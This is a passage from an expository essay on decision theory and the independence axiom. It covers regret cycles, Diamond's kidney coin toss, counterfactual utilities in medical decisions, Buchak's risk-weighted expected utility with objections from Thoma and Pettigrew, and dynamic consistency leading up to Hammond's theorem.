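|---|---|---|---|
| X | $1,000 | $2,000 | $3,000 |
| Y | $2,000 | $3,000 | $1,000 |
| Z | $3,000 | $1,000 | $2,000 |

All three acts give the same prizes with the same probabilities. Suppose an agent with λ = 0.003 chooses between X and Y. X pays $1,000 less than Y in branches 1 and 2, while Y pays $2,000 less than X in branch 3. Since the agent minds one large shortfall more than two small ones, X is worth about 1,988 and Y about 1,866. The comparisons of Y with Z and of Z with X have the same structure, with the branches in a different order, so the agent prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

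This exposes the agent to the usual series of losing trades. A defender could say that an agent with all three acts available has no reason to trade like that. If the agent adds up its regrets over the two acts it turned down, the three acts tie. But then its pairwise preferences are a poor guide to what it should do when it has three options.

Another choice of f would not remove the problem. Koch and colleagues restate a result from earlier work by Giacomo Lanzani and by Sushil Bikhchandani and Uzi Segal. Suppose we want pairwise choices to be transitive for every set of gambles and every way of matching up their payoffs. Then the utility of choosing d must have the form

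u(y_d) + h(y_0, y_1),

where h does not depend on which act the agent chose. The h term is the same on both sides of any comparison and drops out, so the agent chooses exactly as an ordinary expected utility maximiser would. Regret that makes any difference to choices between pairs of gambles will therefore produce a cycle somewhere.

### One kidney and two patients

In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond raised a different kind of case, one that doesn't involve regret. In Bradley and Stefánsson's version, a hospital has one kidney and two patients, Ann and Bob, who need it equally and have an equal right to it. Many people think that tossing a fair coin to decide who gets the kidney is better than giving it outright to Ann, and better than giving it outright to Bob. Expected utility theory can't allow both preferences, because the toss is worth ½u(Ann gets it) + ½u(Bob gets it), and the average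 of two numbers is never larger than both.

It seems to matter that the patient who went without the kidney had a chance of getting it. If the coin landed heads and Bob got the kidney, Ann would have got it had the coin landed tails. This counterfactual concerns another possible outcome of the same act, while the Allais agent's regret concerns an act the agent didn't choose. Bradley and Stefánsson represent both with a single extension of Richard Jeffrey's decision theory.

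In Jeffrey's theory, probabilities and utilities (which he called desirabilities) belong to propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The desirability of a proposition A is an average over the possible worlds w in which A is true:

Des(A) = Σ Des(w) · P(w | A)

Jeffrey's theory does not require separability. But it does not handle Diamond's case as it stands, because Jeffrey did not include propositions about what would have happened otherwise and doubted that anyone would find a workable account of them.

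Bradley and Stefánsson add counterfactuals by replacing each possible world with a list ⟨w, w_1, …, w_n⟩, where w is the actual world and w_i is the world that would have been actual if some supposition S_i, such as "the coin lands tails", had been true. A factual proposition is a condition on w, and a counterfactual such as "Ann would have got the kidney if the coin had landed tails" is a condition on one of the later entries. The agent assigns probabilities and utilities to whole lists, so it can value the same facts differently when the counterfactuals differ.

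An existing theorem by Ethan Bolker applies without new axioms, because sets of lists combine under "and", "or" and "not" just as sets of worlds do. Besides completeness, transitivity and continuity, the theorem's main condition is averaging. If two propositions exclude each other, "one or the other" must rank no higher than the better and no lower than the worse.

We can assign a desirability of 1 to "Bob gets the kidney on heads, and Ann would have got it on tails", and to the same outcome with the names swapped. "Bob gets it on heads, and would have got it on tails as well" has a desirability of 0, as does the same outcome for Ann. The toss is then worth ½ × 1 + ½ × 1 = 1, and giving the kidney to either patient outright is worth 0. Averaging still holds, because the toss is no better than its possible outcomes.

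The Allais choices work similarly. Getting nothing after a risky choice is worse for the agent if the other option would have *guaranteed* a prize. This holds for 1B but not 2B, however the organiser numbers the tickets, so this version avoids the difficulty that Savage's table creates for regret theory.

The improvement over Broome is clearer in Diamond's case than in the Allais case. In the kidney example, the added proposition is only about who would have received what, and fairness follows from the pattern. In the Allais example, "guaranteed to win something" is treated as a property of worlds in its own right, which looks much like one of Broome's redescriptions. Bradley and Stefánsson call their explanation partial, since it leaves open why counterfactuals should matter morally or why people care about them. In his doctoral thesis, *Decision theory and counterfactual evaluation* (2014),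 Stefánsson had already built an ethical theory on this basis, Modal Consequentialism, which he argues fits some entrenched moral intuitions better than classical utilitarianism does.

### What it takes to get expected utility back

Samuelson defended independence by arguing that only one branch ever happens. Bradley and Stefánsson think this conflates separability with *ethical actualism*, the view that only what actually happens matters. An official might think it better that Bob, rather than Ann, was next in line on tails, whoever gets the kidney on heads. This official violates ethical actualism by caring about something that never happened, but still values each branch separately.

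Expected utility needs both ideas, along with a condition on beliefs. The result relies on a background assumption called centring: if a supposition is actually true, then what would be the case under it is simply what is the case. Given centring, an agent's desirabilities form an ordinary expected utility exactly when three conditions hold:

- *Counterfact separability*: the desirability of a plan such as "Bob if heads, Ann if tails" is the sum of the desirabilities of its parts.
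- *Restricted actualism*: once a supposition is false, it makes no difference what would have happened had it been true.
- *Supposition independence*: whether a supposition is true has no bearing on how likely a given result would be under it.

Anyone who prefers the coin toss in Diamond's case breaks restricted actualism, because after heads they still care what tails would have brought.

Bradley and Stefánsson prove that the first condition, counterfact separability, surprisingly constrains beliefs as well as values. It requires claims about what would happen under incompatible suppositions to be probabilistically independent. Reasonable beliefs often violate this requirement. For example, if an agent knows that a prize is in exactly one of two boxes and learns that it would win by opening the left one, it can infer that it would lose by opening the right one. Bradley and Stefánsson conclude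 that rationality does not require maximising expected utility.

The box example is less damaging than it looks, because its two suppositions are things the agent might do, and a follower of Savage would never use those as branches. If the branches are the possible locations of the prize, the problem disappears. Bradley and Stefánsson reply that expected utility theory still fails wherever actual and counterfactual outcomes affect each other's value, however carefully one chooses the branches. This reply is persuasive for Diamond's coin toss, but the argument then depends on the value of fair chances and much less on the theorem about beliefs.

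### Utility over every potential outcome

Statisticians have recently had a version of this dispute about medical treatments. They describe each patient by a set of *potential outcomes*, one for every treatment the patient might receive. An ordinary utility function depends only on the outcome of the treatment the doctor chooses, while a *counterfactual utility* function can depend on all of them. It can therefore assign lower utility to killing a patient who would have lived than to failing to save one who would have died.

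Koch and colleagues show that such utilities are coherent in the sense of von Neumann and Morgenstern. In their setup, the agent ranks probability distributions over complete lists, each containing the decision, all the patient's potential outcomes and any recorded characteristics. The ranking satisfies the four axioms exactly when the expected value of some counterfactual utility function represents it. The proof is von Neumann and Morgenstern's, with these lists as the outcomes.

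The same agent can violate the axioms if we look only at the outcomes it actually receives. In Kahneman and Tversky's choices between chances of $3,000 and $4,000, the second pair of gambles mixes each gamble in the first pair with the same 75 per cent chance of nothing, so the popular answers violate independence over money. Over complete lists, the added part differs between the two gambles because each list records which gamble the agent chose. Independence then doesn't apply, so the conflict goes away.

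This is Broome's redescription with a fixed rule, which is to include in the description of an outcome what every other option would have yielded. The fixed rule is an advantage, but the axioms now constrain much less than they did, and most of the comparisons they still constrain are unfamiliar. The agent has to rank, for example, giving a drug in one population against withholding it in another. Koch and colleagues defend such comparisons with the example of a budget that can pay for a programme in only one of two cities. If the agent only compares treatments within a single population, its choices don't determine its utility function, because adding any term that depends on the patient's potential outcomes but not on the decision leaves every choice unchanged.

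One more axiom restores ordinary utility. It requires the agent to be indifferent between two situations if its decision, the kind of patient, and the chances of each actual result are the same in both, whatever the other treatments would have done. This requirement is close to ethical actualism.

### Russian roulette

The best-known objection is an example from Gelman and Mikhaeil (2024), in *Russian roulette*. A player faces a game that kills with probability 1/6 and can switch to one that kills with probability 1/7. The player's utility function puts "first do no harm" into numbers. Switching counts as +0.5 if it saves a player who would have died in the old game, −1 if it kills a player who would have lived, and 0 if it makes no difference. With independent games, there are four possibilities:

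| Old game | New game | Probability | Value of switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| lives | lives | 30/42 | 0 |
| dies | lives | 6/42 | +0.5 |
| lives | dies | 5/42 | −1 |
| dies | dies | 1/42 | 0 |

The expected value of switching is 0.5 × 6/42 − 5/42 = −2/42 = −1/21, so the player should stay with the deadlier game. Gelman and Mikhaeil consider this conclusion absurd.

They trace the absurdity to treating the result of each spin as a fact about the player, when the cylinder stops where it does by chance. So they propose to take each game's *chance* of survival as its outcome and apply the asymmetric weights afterwards. Switching raises that chance from 5/6 to 6/7, a gain worth 0.5 × (6/7 − 5/6) = 1/84.

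They would still keep the original calculation for some decisions. Suppose the current antidote to a deadly snakebite fails in the 1/6 of people who have a certain genetic condition, and a new one fails in the 1/7 who have a different, unrelated condition. The probabilities are the same as in the roulette example. But with the new antidote, particular people would die whom the old one would have saved, so a doctor might reasonably hesitate to switch.

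Koch and colleagues first reply that the recommendation can be sensible in other decisions. Their example is a judge deciding whether to release a defendant or demand cash bail. Suppose 5/6 of defendants would avoid rearrest if released and 6/7 would under bail. If the two potential outcomes are independent, bail prevents a rearrest in 1/7 of cases and causes one in 5/42. A judge who thinks that harm done by the state weighs more than harm it fails to prevent may prefer release. This is fair, but it shows only that the utility function suits some decisions, which Gelman and Mikhaeil had already granted with their snakebite example.

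Their criticism of the remedy is stronger. The original utility function covers life and death, and there are many ways to extend it to chances in between. If p_0 and p_1 are the chances of survival without and with the switch, the formula

0.5 (1 − p_0) p_1 − p_0 (1 − p_1)

agrees with the original whenever both are 0 or 1. With 5/6 and 6/7 it gives −1/21 again. A different extension asks only which chance is larger, and makes switching worth 0.5. Gelman and Mikhaeil used the size of the difference and got 1/84. Someone has to choose between these, and the principle of doing no harm doesn't settle it. Koch and colleagues also point out that the extensions which favour switching simply recommend whichever of two options has the higher survival rate, so the asymmetry that motivated the whole exercise no longer affects the decision.

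They also show that such an extension can break independence even over complete lists. Suppose the new treatment saves everyone in one population and kills everyone in another, while the old treatment does the reverse. Under the extension that considers only which chance is larger, giving the new treatment is worth 0.5 in the first population and 0 in the second. If each population is then mixed with the second, with 40% from the original population and 60% from the second, both mixtures score 0. The preference for the first population over the second is lost, although independence requires it to hold between the mixtures too.

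The proposed remedy is arbitrary in its details, but the distinction behind it seems right, because no one could have identified the victims of a random spin beforehand. In a blog post that shares the title *An Axiomatic Foundation for Decisions with Counterfactual Utility*, Gelman wrote that he does not see the appeal of counterfactual utilities and has never thought that "regret" makes sense as a concept in decision theory.

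### Three treatments for tuberculosis

Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, object that minimising harm can go in a circle. They rank six results for a patient with latent tuberculosis, from worst to best: death, extensively drug-resistant disease, multidrug-resistant disease, latent disease, cure with side effects, and cure without them. In their invented data, the three options do as follows:

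| Option | Worse result | Better result |
|---|---|---|
| No treatment | death (1/6) | latent disease (5/6) |
| Strong antibiotics | extensively resistant disease (1/2) | cure with side effects (1/2) |
| Weak antibiotics | multidrug-resistant disease (5/6) | cure without side effects (1/6) |

Suppose a doctor switches treatments whenever the new one helps at least as many patients as it harms. Strong antibiotics do better than no treatment for between 1/2 and 2/3 of patients, depending on the joint distribution of the potential outcomes. Weak antibiotics do better than strong ones for between 1/2 and 2/3. The doctor therefore switches from no treatment to strong antibiotics, and then to weak ones. But weak antibiotics do worse than doing nothing for between 2/3 and 5/6 of patients, so the doctor ends up with a treatment that harms most patients.

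Sawant and Stensrud attribute the cycle to counting how many patients do better on one treatment than another, which gives a patient rescued from death the same weight as one spared some nausea. They recommend comparing average utilities of actual outcomes, which can't produce a cycle once the doctor has fixed a scale. The decision then depends entirely on the choice of scale. Numbering the results from 1 to 6 gives every treatment an average of 3.5, and other scales that respect the ranking of results can put the three treatments in any order. Counting the size of gains and losses is also not enough by itself to prevent cycles, as we saw with Bell's formula above.

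Koch and colleagues reply that the doctor should score all three treatments with one utility function that depends on all three potential outcomes, instead of comparing the treatments in pairs. Each treatment then has a single score, so the ranking can't be cyclic. One such score is the expected number of alternatives that a treatment beats. If the potential outcomes are independent, leaving the patient untreated scores 10/9, strong antibiotics 1 and weak antibiotics 8/9. The ranking is consistent, but its top option carries a 1/6 chance of death within the year.

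Using a single score has its own drawback, because the ranking of two options may depend on a third. In one of Koch and colleagues' examples, option a always succeeds and option b succeeds half the time, but the utility of choosing a is high only when option c would have failed. The agent prefers a to b if c would succeed a quarter of the time, and b to a if c would succeed three quarters of the time. Koch and colleagues treat this dependence as a feature that some decision-makers may want, though a doctor may find it no easier to defend than cyclic preferences.

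### Why data rarely settle the matter

A doctor who accepts that utility can depend on what would otherwise have happened usually can't calculate the expected utility, because each patient receives only one treatment and nobody observes how the same patient would have done under the others. A randomised trial shows how often patients do well under each treatment, but not how often a patient who does well under one would have done badly under another.

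The roulette example shows how much depends on this. Let k be the probability that the new game kills someone who would have lived in the old one. Since the new game has 1/42 fewer deaths overall, it must save k + 1/42, and the expected value of switching is

0.5 (k + 1/42) − k = 1/84 − k/2.

The survival rates of 5/6 and 6/7 allow any k from 0 to 1/7, so the value of switching could be anywhere from 1/84 to −5/84. If outcomes under the two treatments are independent, k is 5/42 and the value of switching is −1/21. No trial, however large, can determine k. Researchers can narrow the range by assuming, for instance, that patients who do well under one treatment tend to do well under the other, but a trial can't test that assumption either. They can also judge each option by its worst case within the range, but this may not produce a recommendation.

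*Additive* utilities avoid the difficulty. A utility function is additive if it is a sum of terms that each look at one potential outcome. An average of a sum is the sum of the averages, so a trial that estimates how each treatment does on its own supplies everything the doctor needs. The roulette utility isn't additive. With 1 for survival and 0 for death, the value of switching is

0.5 y_1 − y_0 + 0.5 y_0 y_1,

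and the average of the last term depends on how often the same person would survive both games.

Koch and Imai (2025) prove in *Statistical Decision Theory with Counterfactual Loss* that additivity is also necessary. They assume strong ignorability, which roughly means that, among patients with the same recorded characteristics, the treatment a patient gets is unrelated to that patient's potential outcomes. Under that assumption, the data determine the expected value of a counterfactual utility in every possible population if and only if the utility is additive.

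Additivity rules out much of what people wanted counterfactual utilities for. An agent with an additive utility function may care how well the other treatments would have done, but it must be indifferent to whether the patients those treatments would have saved are the same ones who died. With only two options, the agent chooses as it would under some ordinary utility function, so "do no harm" has no separate effect on its choices. With three or more options, additive utilities can express preferences that no ordinary utility function can, including the one in the example where the value of a depends on c.

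This problem doesn't arise in the philosophers' gambles, because the agent knows what would otherwise have happened. The Allais prizes are listed in a table for each ticket, and whoever tosses a coin to allocate the kidney knows who would have received it if the coin had landed the other way. The agent can therefore apply any counterfactual utility function, and the only remaining question is whether it should.

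## Rules that score a gamble as a whole

Allais's other defence leaves the outcomes unchanged, so winning nothing has the same utility whatever the other tickets would have paid. On this defence, the agent also cares how its chances are spread across the outcomes, which a weighted sum of utilities cannot take into account. The rules in this section keep one fixed utility for each outcome and change how the utilities combine.

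These rules violate what the philosopher Lara Buchak calls global neutrality. As Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality*, an agent is globally neutral if improving one branch by a fixed amount of utility adds the same amount to the act's value whatever the branches originally yielded.

A rule that gives up separability can easily treat an improvement as a loss. The variance-averse agent above, which subtracts a hundredth of the variance from the average payoff, values a coin toss for $1,000 or nothing at 500 − 2,500 = −2,000, so it would pay to avoid a gamble that can't lose money. A better rule has to let spread matter without making this mistake.

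### Counting up from the worst outcome

In 1982, the economist John Quiggin published a rule that scores a gamble as a whole, now known as *rank-dependent utility*. Buchak's *risk-weighted expected utility*, from her 2013 book *Risk and Rationality*, has the same form but uses the agent's own probabilities. She offers it as a standard of rational choice, whereas most earlier alternatives to expected utility were meant only to describe how people behave.

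Put the outcomes in order from worst, x_1, to best, x_n. Then, in the version that Buchak gives in *Revisiting Risk and Rationality*, the value of the gamble is

u(x_1) + Σ r(P_j) [u(x_j) − u(x_(j−1))],

where the sum runs from j = 2 to n and P_j is the probability of getting x_j or something better. The agent is sure of at least the worst outcome, so that counts in full. Each further step up counts in proportion to r(P_j), where r is the agent's *risk function*. It runs from r(0) = 0 to r(1) = 1 and never decreases, so raising a payoff never lowers the score.

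If r(p) = p, the formula reduces to expected utility. Buchak's usual example of a cautious agent has r(p) = p². This agent values a coin flip that yields 100 units of utility on heads and nothing on tails at 0 + ¼ × 100 = 25, and would rather have 30 for certain. The two outcomes are equally likely, but the better one gets a weight of ¼ and the worse one ¾. An agent with r(p) = 0 for every p below 1 considers only the worst outcome.

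Now take the Allais gambles, with utilities of 0 for nothing, 1 for $1 million and 2 for $5 million:

- 1A: 1
- 1B: r(0.99) × 1 + r(0.10) × 1 = 0.9801 + 0.01 = 0.9901
- 2A: r(0.11) × 1 = 0.0121
- 2B: r(0.10) × 2 = 0.02

The agent chooses 1A and 2B, as many people do. With this risk function, it makes the same choices for any utility of $5 million between 1.21 and 2.99.

Two changes turn 1B into 1A in Savage's table. Ticket 1 goes up from nothing to $1 million, and tickets 2 to 11 go down from $5 million to $1 million. The same changes turn 2B into 2A. Lowering tickets 2 to 11 reduces the gamble's value by r(0.10) × 1 = 0.01 in both cases. But raising ticket 1 adds r(1) − r(0.99) = 0.0199 in the first case and only r(0.11) − r(0.10) = 0.0021 in the second. Separability fails because raising ticket 1 adds over nine times as much value when tickets 12 to 100 pay $1 million as when they pay nothing.

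This happens because the agent applies r to the combined probability of all the tickets that do at least as well, and the other payoffs determine which tickets those are. Under expected utility, the improvement would be worth 0.01 in both cases.

Some separability remains, because independence still holds among gambles that rank the branches in the same order. The Allais gambles don't meet this condition, since ticket 1 ranks below tickets 12 to 100 in 1B but above them in 2A.

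The restriction matters in practice because people simplify decisions by grouping branches together. R. A. Briggs objects that Buchak's agent can't simplify this way, using the example of buying a frozen yogurt that may be cursed and may come with a free topping. Buchak replies that the agent can still assess the cursed branches separately, since all of them are worse than all the uncursed ones. It can't separate the branches with a topping from those without, because each group mixes good and bad outcomes. This is a real limitation, although the agent can still make the split a sensible customer would want.

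### Whether the extra caution is rational

Buchak's defence is that two people can agree about how good and how likely the prizes are, and still disagree about how much a bad result in one branch should count against a good one in another. Someone who gives more weight to the worse branches has a reason to choose 1A, because its worst outcome is much better than 1B's. That reason doesn't apply to 2A, since 2A and 2B have the same worst outcome.

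Some people seem to reason like this. In *Replies to Commentators*, Buchak (2017) notes that MacCrimmon also asked his subjects which of two prepared arguments was more logical. In his first experiment, 80 per cent picked the argument for the Allais choices, about twice the share that made those choices. In his second, which described the options less numerically, 50 per cent did. The philosopher James Joyce instead explains the choices by saying that people treat the sure million as already theirs and overreact to losing it. In a 2003 study with health outcomes, only seven of the people who made Allais-type choices explained both of them. Two gave reasons that fit Buchak's account, two gave reasons that fit Joyce's, and three gave a mix of both.

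The philosopher Richard Pettigrew argues that only expected utility maximisers are rational, because they estimate the values of their options more accurately. Suppose an agent can bet on heads, bet on tails, or take 50 for certain, where each bet pays 100 or nothing. An expected utility maximiser values all three options at 50, while Buchak's agent values the bets at 25 each. Buchak's agent is less accurate however the coin lands. One bet turns out to be worth 100 and the other 0, so the squared errors add up to 50² + 50² = 5,000 for the expected utility maximiser and 75² + 25² = 6,250 for Buchak's agent.

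Buchak answers that the value of an act is not a forecast of what it will pay. She accepts that her agent therefore can't regard its valuations as accurate estimates in the usual sense. This reply seems right, because a cautious person who values a bet at 25 knows that it will never pay 25, and the squared-error measure already counts errors about good and bad results equally.

Pettigrew, however, thinks the preferences of Buchak's agent can be rational, because they maximise expected utility once the outcomes are redescribed, this time as pairs of an outcome and the gamble it came from. Each pair's utility is the outcome's old utility multiplied by its weight and divided by its probability. Suppose a gamble offers utilities of 3, 5 and 6 with probabilities of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.4. If r(p) = p², its value under Buchak's rule is 4.14. The new utilities are 5.1, 5.5 and 2.4, and their probability-weighted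 sum is also 4.14.

But the best outcome now has the lowest utility. Worse, the order depends on where the scale starts. Subtracting 5 from the original utilities doesn't change the agent's preferences, but it makes the new utilities −3.4, 0 and 0.4, so the best outcome has the highest utility again. Buchak concludes that the new numbers don't measure anything recognisable about what the agent wants. The weighted sum is right only because the new utilities are chosen to reproduce the answer from her formula.

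### Caution as a desire about chances

Stefánsson and Bradley (2017), in *What Is Risk Aversion?*, agree with Buchak that expected utility theory conflates two attitudes. They borrow an example from Bengt Hansson about a professional gambler who owns one copy of a favourite book. He turns down an even chance of having three copies or none because he has no use for the second and third copies, not because he is afraid of risk. Expected utility theory represents his refusal and a nervous person's refusal the same way, as diminishing returns to books.

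Stefánsson and Bradley disagree with Buchak about what the second attitude is. She holds that the risk function describes how an agent structures the pursuit of its aims, and is neither a belief nor a desire. They reply that a cautious person would rather have $5 than an even chance of $10, and will hedge or refuse bets to get the sure amount. By Buchak's own criterion, that attitude is a desire, because the person tries to make the world match it.

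Stefánsson and Bradley extend Jeffrey's theory to propositions about objective chances, such as "the chance of winning $100 is one half". Write D(x) for the desirability of a chance x of winning $100, with D(0) = 0 and D(1) = 1. Expected utility theory requires D(x) = x. They show that this amounts to *chance neutrality*, meaning that once the agent knows whether it got the prize, it doesn't care what the chance was. They consider chance neutrality a claim about what is worth wanting, which an agent can reject without being inconsistent. The people who wanted a coin toss to decide who got the kidney reject it.

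This makes caution a form of value dependence again, since the value of winning or losing can depend on how likely winning was. It also allows different attitudes to risk for different goods. A person can be indifferent to risk in the casino but cautious about his health, whereas Buchak's agent applies one risk function to all goods.

Another advantage of Stefánsson and Bradley's account is that it can explain a preference for known chances over unknown ones. Suppose one coin is fair and another has either two heads or two tails, but the agent has no idea which. Most people would pay more for a $10 bet on heads with the fair coin, although they are equally confident of heads with both. Buchak's formula gives the two bets the same value because it uses only the probability of heads, which is one half for each. On Stefánsson and Bradley's account, the fair coin gives a half chance for certain,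 while the other coin gives either a full chance or none. If D now measures the desirability of chances of the $10, the first bet is worth D(½) and the second is worth the average of D(0) and D(1), which is ½. An agent whose D(½) is above ½ therefore prefers the fair coin.

That condition fits awkwardly with Kahneman and Tversky's data, in which the typical subject valued a 50% chance of $100 at only $36. If the same person prefers the fair coin at these stakes, D(½) is above ½, so $36 must be worth more than half as much as $100. The low valuation then comes from diminishing returns to money, while the person's attitude to chances makes the bet more attractive. This is coherent, but it isn't the dislike of risk that the theory was meant to capture. Stefánsson and Bradley also put no restriction on the shape of D, so their account explains more patterns than Buchak's partly because it rules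 out fewer.

### Many small gambles

Samuelson offered a colleague an even chance of winning $200 or losing $100. The colleague refused, but said he would take a series of a hundred such bets. Samuelson proved that an expected utility maximiser must refuse the series if it would refuse the single bet at every level of wealth it might reach during the series. This holds even though the hundred bets bring $5,000 on average and have less than a 0.5 per cent chance of losing money overall.

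Explaining caution about small bets by diminishing returns to money also has absurd results. Stefánsson and Bradley cite a calculation by the economist Matthew Rabin. Suppose an expected utility maximiser refuses an even chance of losing $100 or winning $125 whenever their wealth is below $300,000. With $290,000, they must also refuse an even chance of losing $600 or winning $36 billion.

Under Buchak's rule, the colleague can consistently refuse one bet and accept a hundred. With r(p) = p² and utility equal to dollars, one bet is worth −100 + ¼ × 300 = −25. Two together are worth −12.50, three are worth about 9.38, and a hundred are worth 4,004.56.

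However, Thoma (2019), in *Risk Aversion and the Long Run*, argues that this success undermines the rule. People take many small gambles over a lifetime, such as investing savings, catching trains that may be late and eating in unreliable restaurants. An agent that chooses resolutely, by picking the best plan for the whole series and carrying it out, will accept all hundred bets. As the number of independent repetitions grows, the value per bet under Buchak's rule approaches the bet's ordinary expected utility. The colleague should therefore have accepted the bet at lunch, because it was just one of these many gambles.

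How an agent groups its decisions matters even when the decisions are unrelated. In one of Thoma's examples, someone can cycle to work, which always takes the same time, or take a train that may be early or late. If the stakes match those in Samuelson's bet, Buchak's agent cycles when it plans two days at a time and takes the train when it plans three days at a time.

Thoma considers two responses. The agent could replace resolute choice with sophisticated choice, predicting its later decisions and planning around them. It would then expect to refuse the last bet, and therefore the one before, and so on back to the first. The agent would still refuse, as the colleague does, but it would miss an almost certain profit and would pay up to $4,004.56 for someone to force it to accept. Alternatively, the agent could be free to group its decisions in any way. Almost any series of acceptances and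 refusals would then fit the same risk function, which would no longer describe a stable character trait or be much use as a guide to choice.

Buchak's position, set out before Thoma's paper, closes the second way out but not the first. She accepts in *Replies to Commentators* that an agent should ultimately solve the full decision problem, with every relevant possibility included, so it can't choose a convenient grouping. But she doesn't take a side between resolute and sophisticated choice. She argues that resolute choice suits a view of the agent as a single person who lasts through time, while sophisticated choice suits a view of the agent as a succession of momentary selves. A defender who wants to keep the colleague's caution therefore has to favour the second view. Even that may not be enough, because Thoma argues that a sophisticated agent can also have reason to accept when the series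 of gambles has no known end.

Small gambles average out over a lifetime, but an offer of $1 million or $5 million doesn't. For offers that large, the more pressing objection comes from Thoma and Weisberg (2017), in *Risk writ large*. Because a million dollars is itself a gamble over how the rest of one's life will go, they replace each prize with a bell curve of possible utilities centred on 0, 1 or 2. If the standard deviation is 0.2 or more, no risk function of the form r(p) = p^k produces the Allais choices. At 0.1, some do, but then the agent must be practically certain that its life will go better with the million than without.

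Buchak first replies that the curves should be lopsided, because a million dollars mostly protects people against the worst lives. Lopsided curves and a lower utility for $5 million recover the Allais choices with a spread she gives as 0.17. But 0.17 is the curve's scale parameter, and the lopsidedness shrinks the standard deviation to about 0.106, which is hardly better than before.

Her second, stronger reply is that people who answer Allais's question treat it as a thought experiment with no further uncertainty, and in that setting their reasoning is sound and her rule captures it. This defends the claim that such caution can be rational, but it doesn't show that her rule and expected utility lead to different choices in many real decisions.

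### Maximising long-run growth

*On The Independence Axiom* (2026), a LessWrong post, argues against independence by considering long runs of gambles. It draws on ergodicity economics, a research programme led by the physicist Ole Peters, which evaluates a gamble by how fast one person's wealth would grow if the gamble were repeated indefinitely.

Suppose an agent's wealth rises by 50 per cent when a fair coin lands heads and falls by 40 per cent when it lands tails. Average wealth grows by 5 per cent a round, and after a hundred rounds it is about 131 times the starting amount. But one win and one loss multiply wealth by 1.5 × 0.6 = 0.9, so an agent with fifty of each is left with about half a per cent of its starting wealth. The average is high because of a few very lucky players. An agent that wants its own wealth to grow should not stake everything on this game.

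According to the post, such an agent uses the logarithm of wealth when gains compound and dollars when gains add up. Its utility function therefore depends on the process it faces, which the author says violates independence.

For any one process, this is wrong. If gains compound, wealth after T rounds is W_T = W_0 g_1 g_2 … g_T, where each g is the factor for one round. The growth rate per round is

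(1/T) ln(W_T / W_0) = (ln W_T − ln W_0) / T.

W_0 and T are the same whatever the agent chooses, so ranking plans by expected growth means ranking them by the expected value of ln W_T. This is expected utility, Σ p_i u(x_i), with u = ln, so it satisfies independence. A commenter made this point, and the author agreed that the two rules coincide when gains compound. When gains only add up, the agent maximises average dollars, which is expected utility with a linear utility function.

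The author then argued that independence fails when the common part of two gambles changes the process. Suppose an agent has $100 and, if a coin lands heads, will choose between keeping the money and accepting an even chance of ending up with $150 or $60. The risky option has an average outcome of $105, but in logarithms it is only as good as a sure $94.87. If tails would lead to compounding gains, the author's rule scores the whole gamble in logarithms, and the agent keeps its $100. If tails would lead to additive gains, the rule may score the gamble in dollars, and the agent takes the risk.

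This would violate independence, but wanting growth gives the agent no reason to do it. If the coin lands heads, the agent's wealth follows the same path regardless of what tails would have paid. The reversal comes from using a single transformation for both branches.

The additive case is doubtful even when judged by growth. For a bet x that is small relative to wealth W, ln(W + x) − ln W is close to x/W, so an agent with logarithmic utility already treats small bets almost as if only their average payoff mattered. The rules differ noticeably when a bet could take a large part of the agent's wealth. In those cases, as the same commenter noted, counting plain dollars exposes the agent to ruin, so it serves growth poorly.

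The post has a better argument that doesn't depend on growth. An agent that violates independence can still avoid a series of losing trades if it keeps to the plan it made at the start.

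## Choosing after one branch has been ruled out

The agents above chose once, before learning anything. Often an agent chooses after learning that a branch that mattered to its plan is no longer possible. An expected utility maximiser can ignore that branch, because it added the same amount to the value of every option. An agent with non-separable preferences has to decide whether the branch should still affect its choice.

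### An Allais choice in two stages

Suppose the organiser of gambles 1A and 1B draws one of the 100 tickets in Savage's table and at first announces only whether its number is above 11. If the number is above 11, the agent gets $1 million and makes no choice. Otherwise, the agent chooses between a sure $1 million and a 10/11 chance of $5 million. Planning to take the sure million amounts to choosing 1A, and planning to gamble amounts to choosing 1B.

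The cautious agent from the last section has the risk function r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for nothing, $1 million and $5 million. Before the announcement it values 1A at 1 and 1B at 0.9901, so it plans to take the sure million. Then it hears that the number is 11 or lower. If it applies its rule to the remaining possibilities, the sure million is still worth 1, but the gamble is worth (10/11)² × 2 ≈ 1.65. It therefore takes the gamble and ends up with 1B instead of the 1A it had planned to choose.

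If tickets 12 to 100 pay nothing instead, the same tree offers a choice between 2A and 2B. The cautious agent plans to gamble and then does, but another agent might not follow through. In *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018), Thoma adapts this pair of trees from Machina's *Dynamic Consistency and Non-expected Utility Models of Choice under Uncertainty* (1989). Thoma describes an agent called Frieda who makes the Allais choices but prefers the sure million once only tickets 1 to 11 remain. Frieda carries out her plan in the first tree, but in the second she plans for 2B and ends up with 2A.

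After a low number, the two trees offer the same prizes with the same chances. An agent that considers only what can still happen must therefore choose the same way in both, so it abandons its plan in one of them. If it is indifferent between the options, adding a small bonus to one breaks the tie.

### How a trader profits

Suppose the cautious agent owns 1B, and its utility is proportional to dollars for amounts below $1 million, including small losses. A trader offers to replace 1B with 1A for a fee of $5,000. The agent accepts, because a sure $995,000 is worth 0.995 and 1B is worth only 0.9901. If the number turns out to be 11 or lower, the trader offers a 10/11 chance of $5 million in return for the sure million and another $5,000. The agent accepts again. This is how it does on each ticket:

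| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keeping 1B | $0 | $5,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| Making both trades | −$10,000 | $4,990,000 | $995,000 |

The agent would have done better on every ticket by refusing to trade.

An agent that foresees the second trade will refuse the first, but a trader can profit from its foresight too. In the two-stage tree without those trades, the agent knows that it will gamble after a low number, so the tree is worth 0.9901 to it. It would therefore pay up to $9,900 for someone to commit it beforehand to taking the sure million. Whatever the ticket, it ends up with $991,000 if the price is $9,000, but it could have had $1,000,000 by paying nothing and taking the sure million when the time came.

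For the same reason, the agent would pay up to $9,900 to make its choice before hearing the announcement. An expected utility maximiser never has reason to pay to avoid free information if hearing it doesn't change the payoffs.

### Hammond's theorem

The economist Peter Hammond showed that the trouble is general. Hammond (1988), in *Consequentialist foundations for expected utility*, derived independence from conditions on behaviour in decision trees. As Sarin and Wakker (1998), in *Dynamic Choice and NonExpected Utility*, set out the argument, it has three premises, and the agent must satisfy them in every possible tree:

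- *Dynamic consistency*: the agent later carries out the plan it judged best at the start.
- *Decision-tree separability*: a choice at any point in the tree depends only on what can still happen from there.
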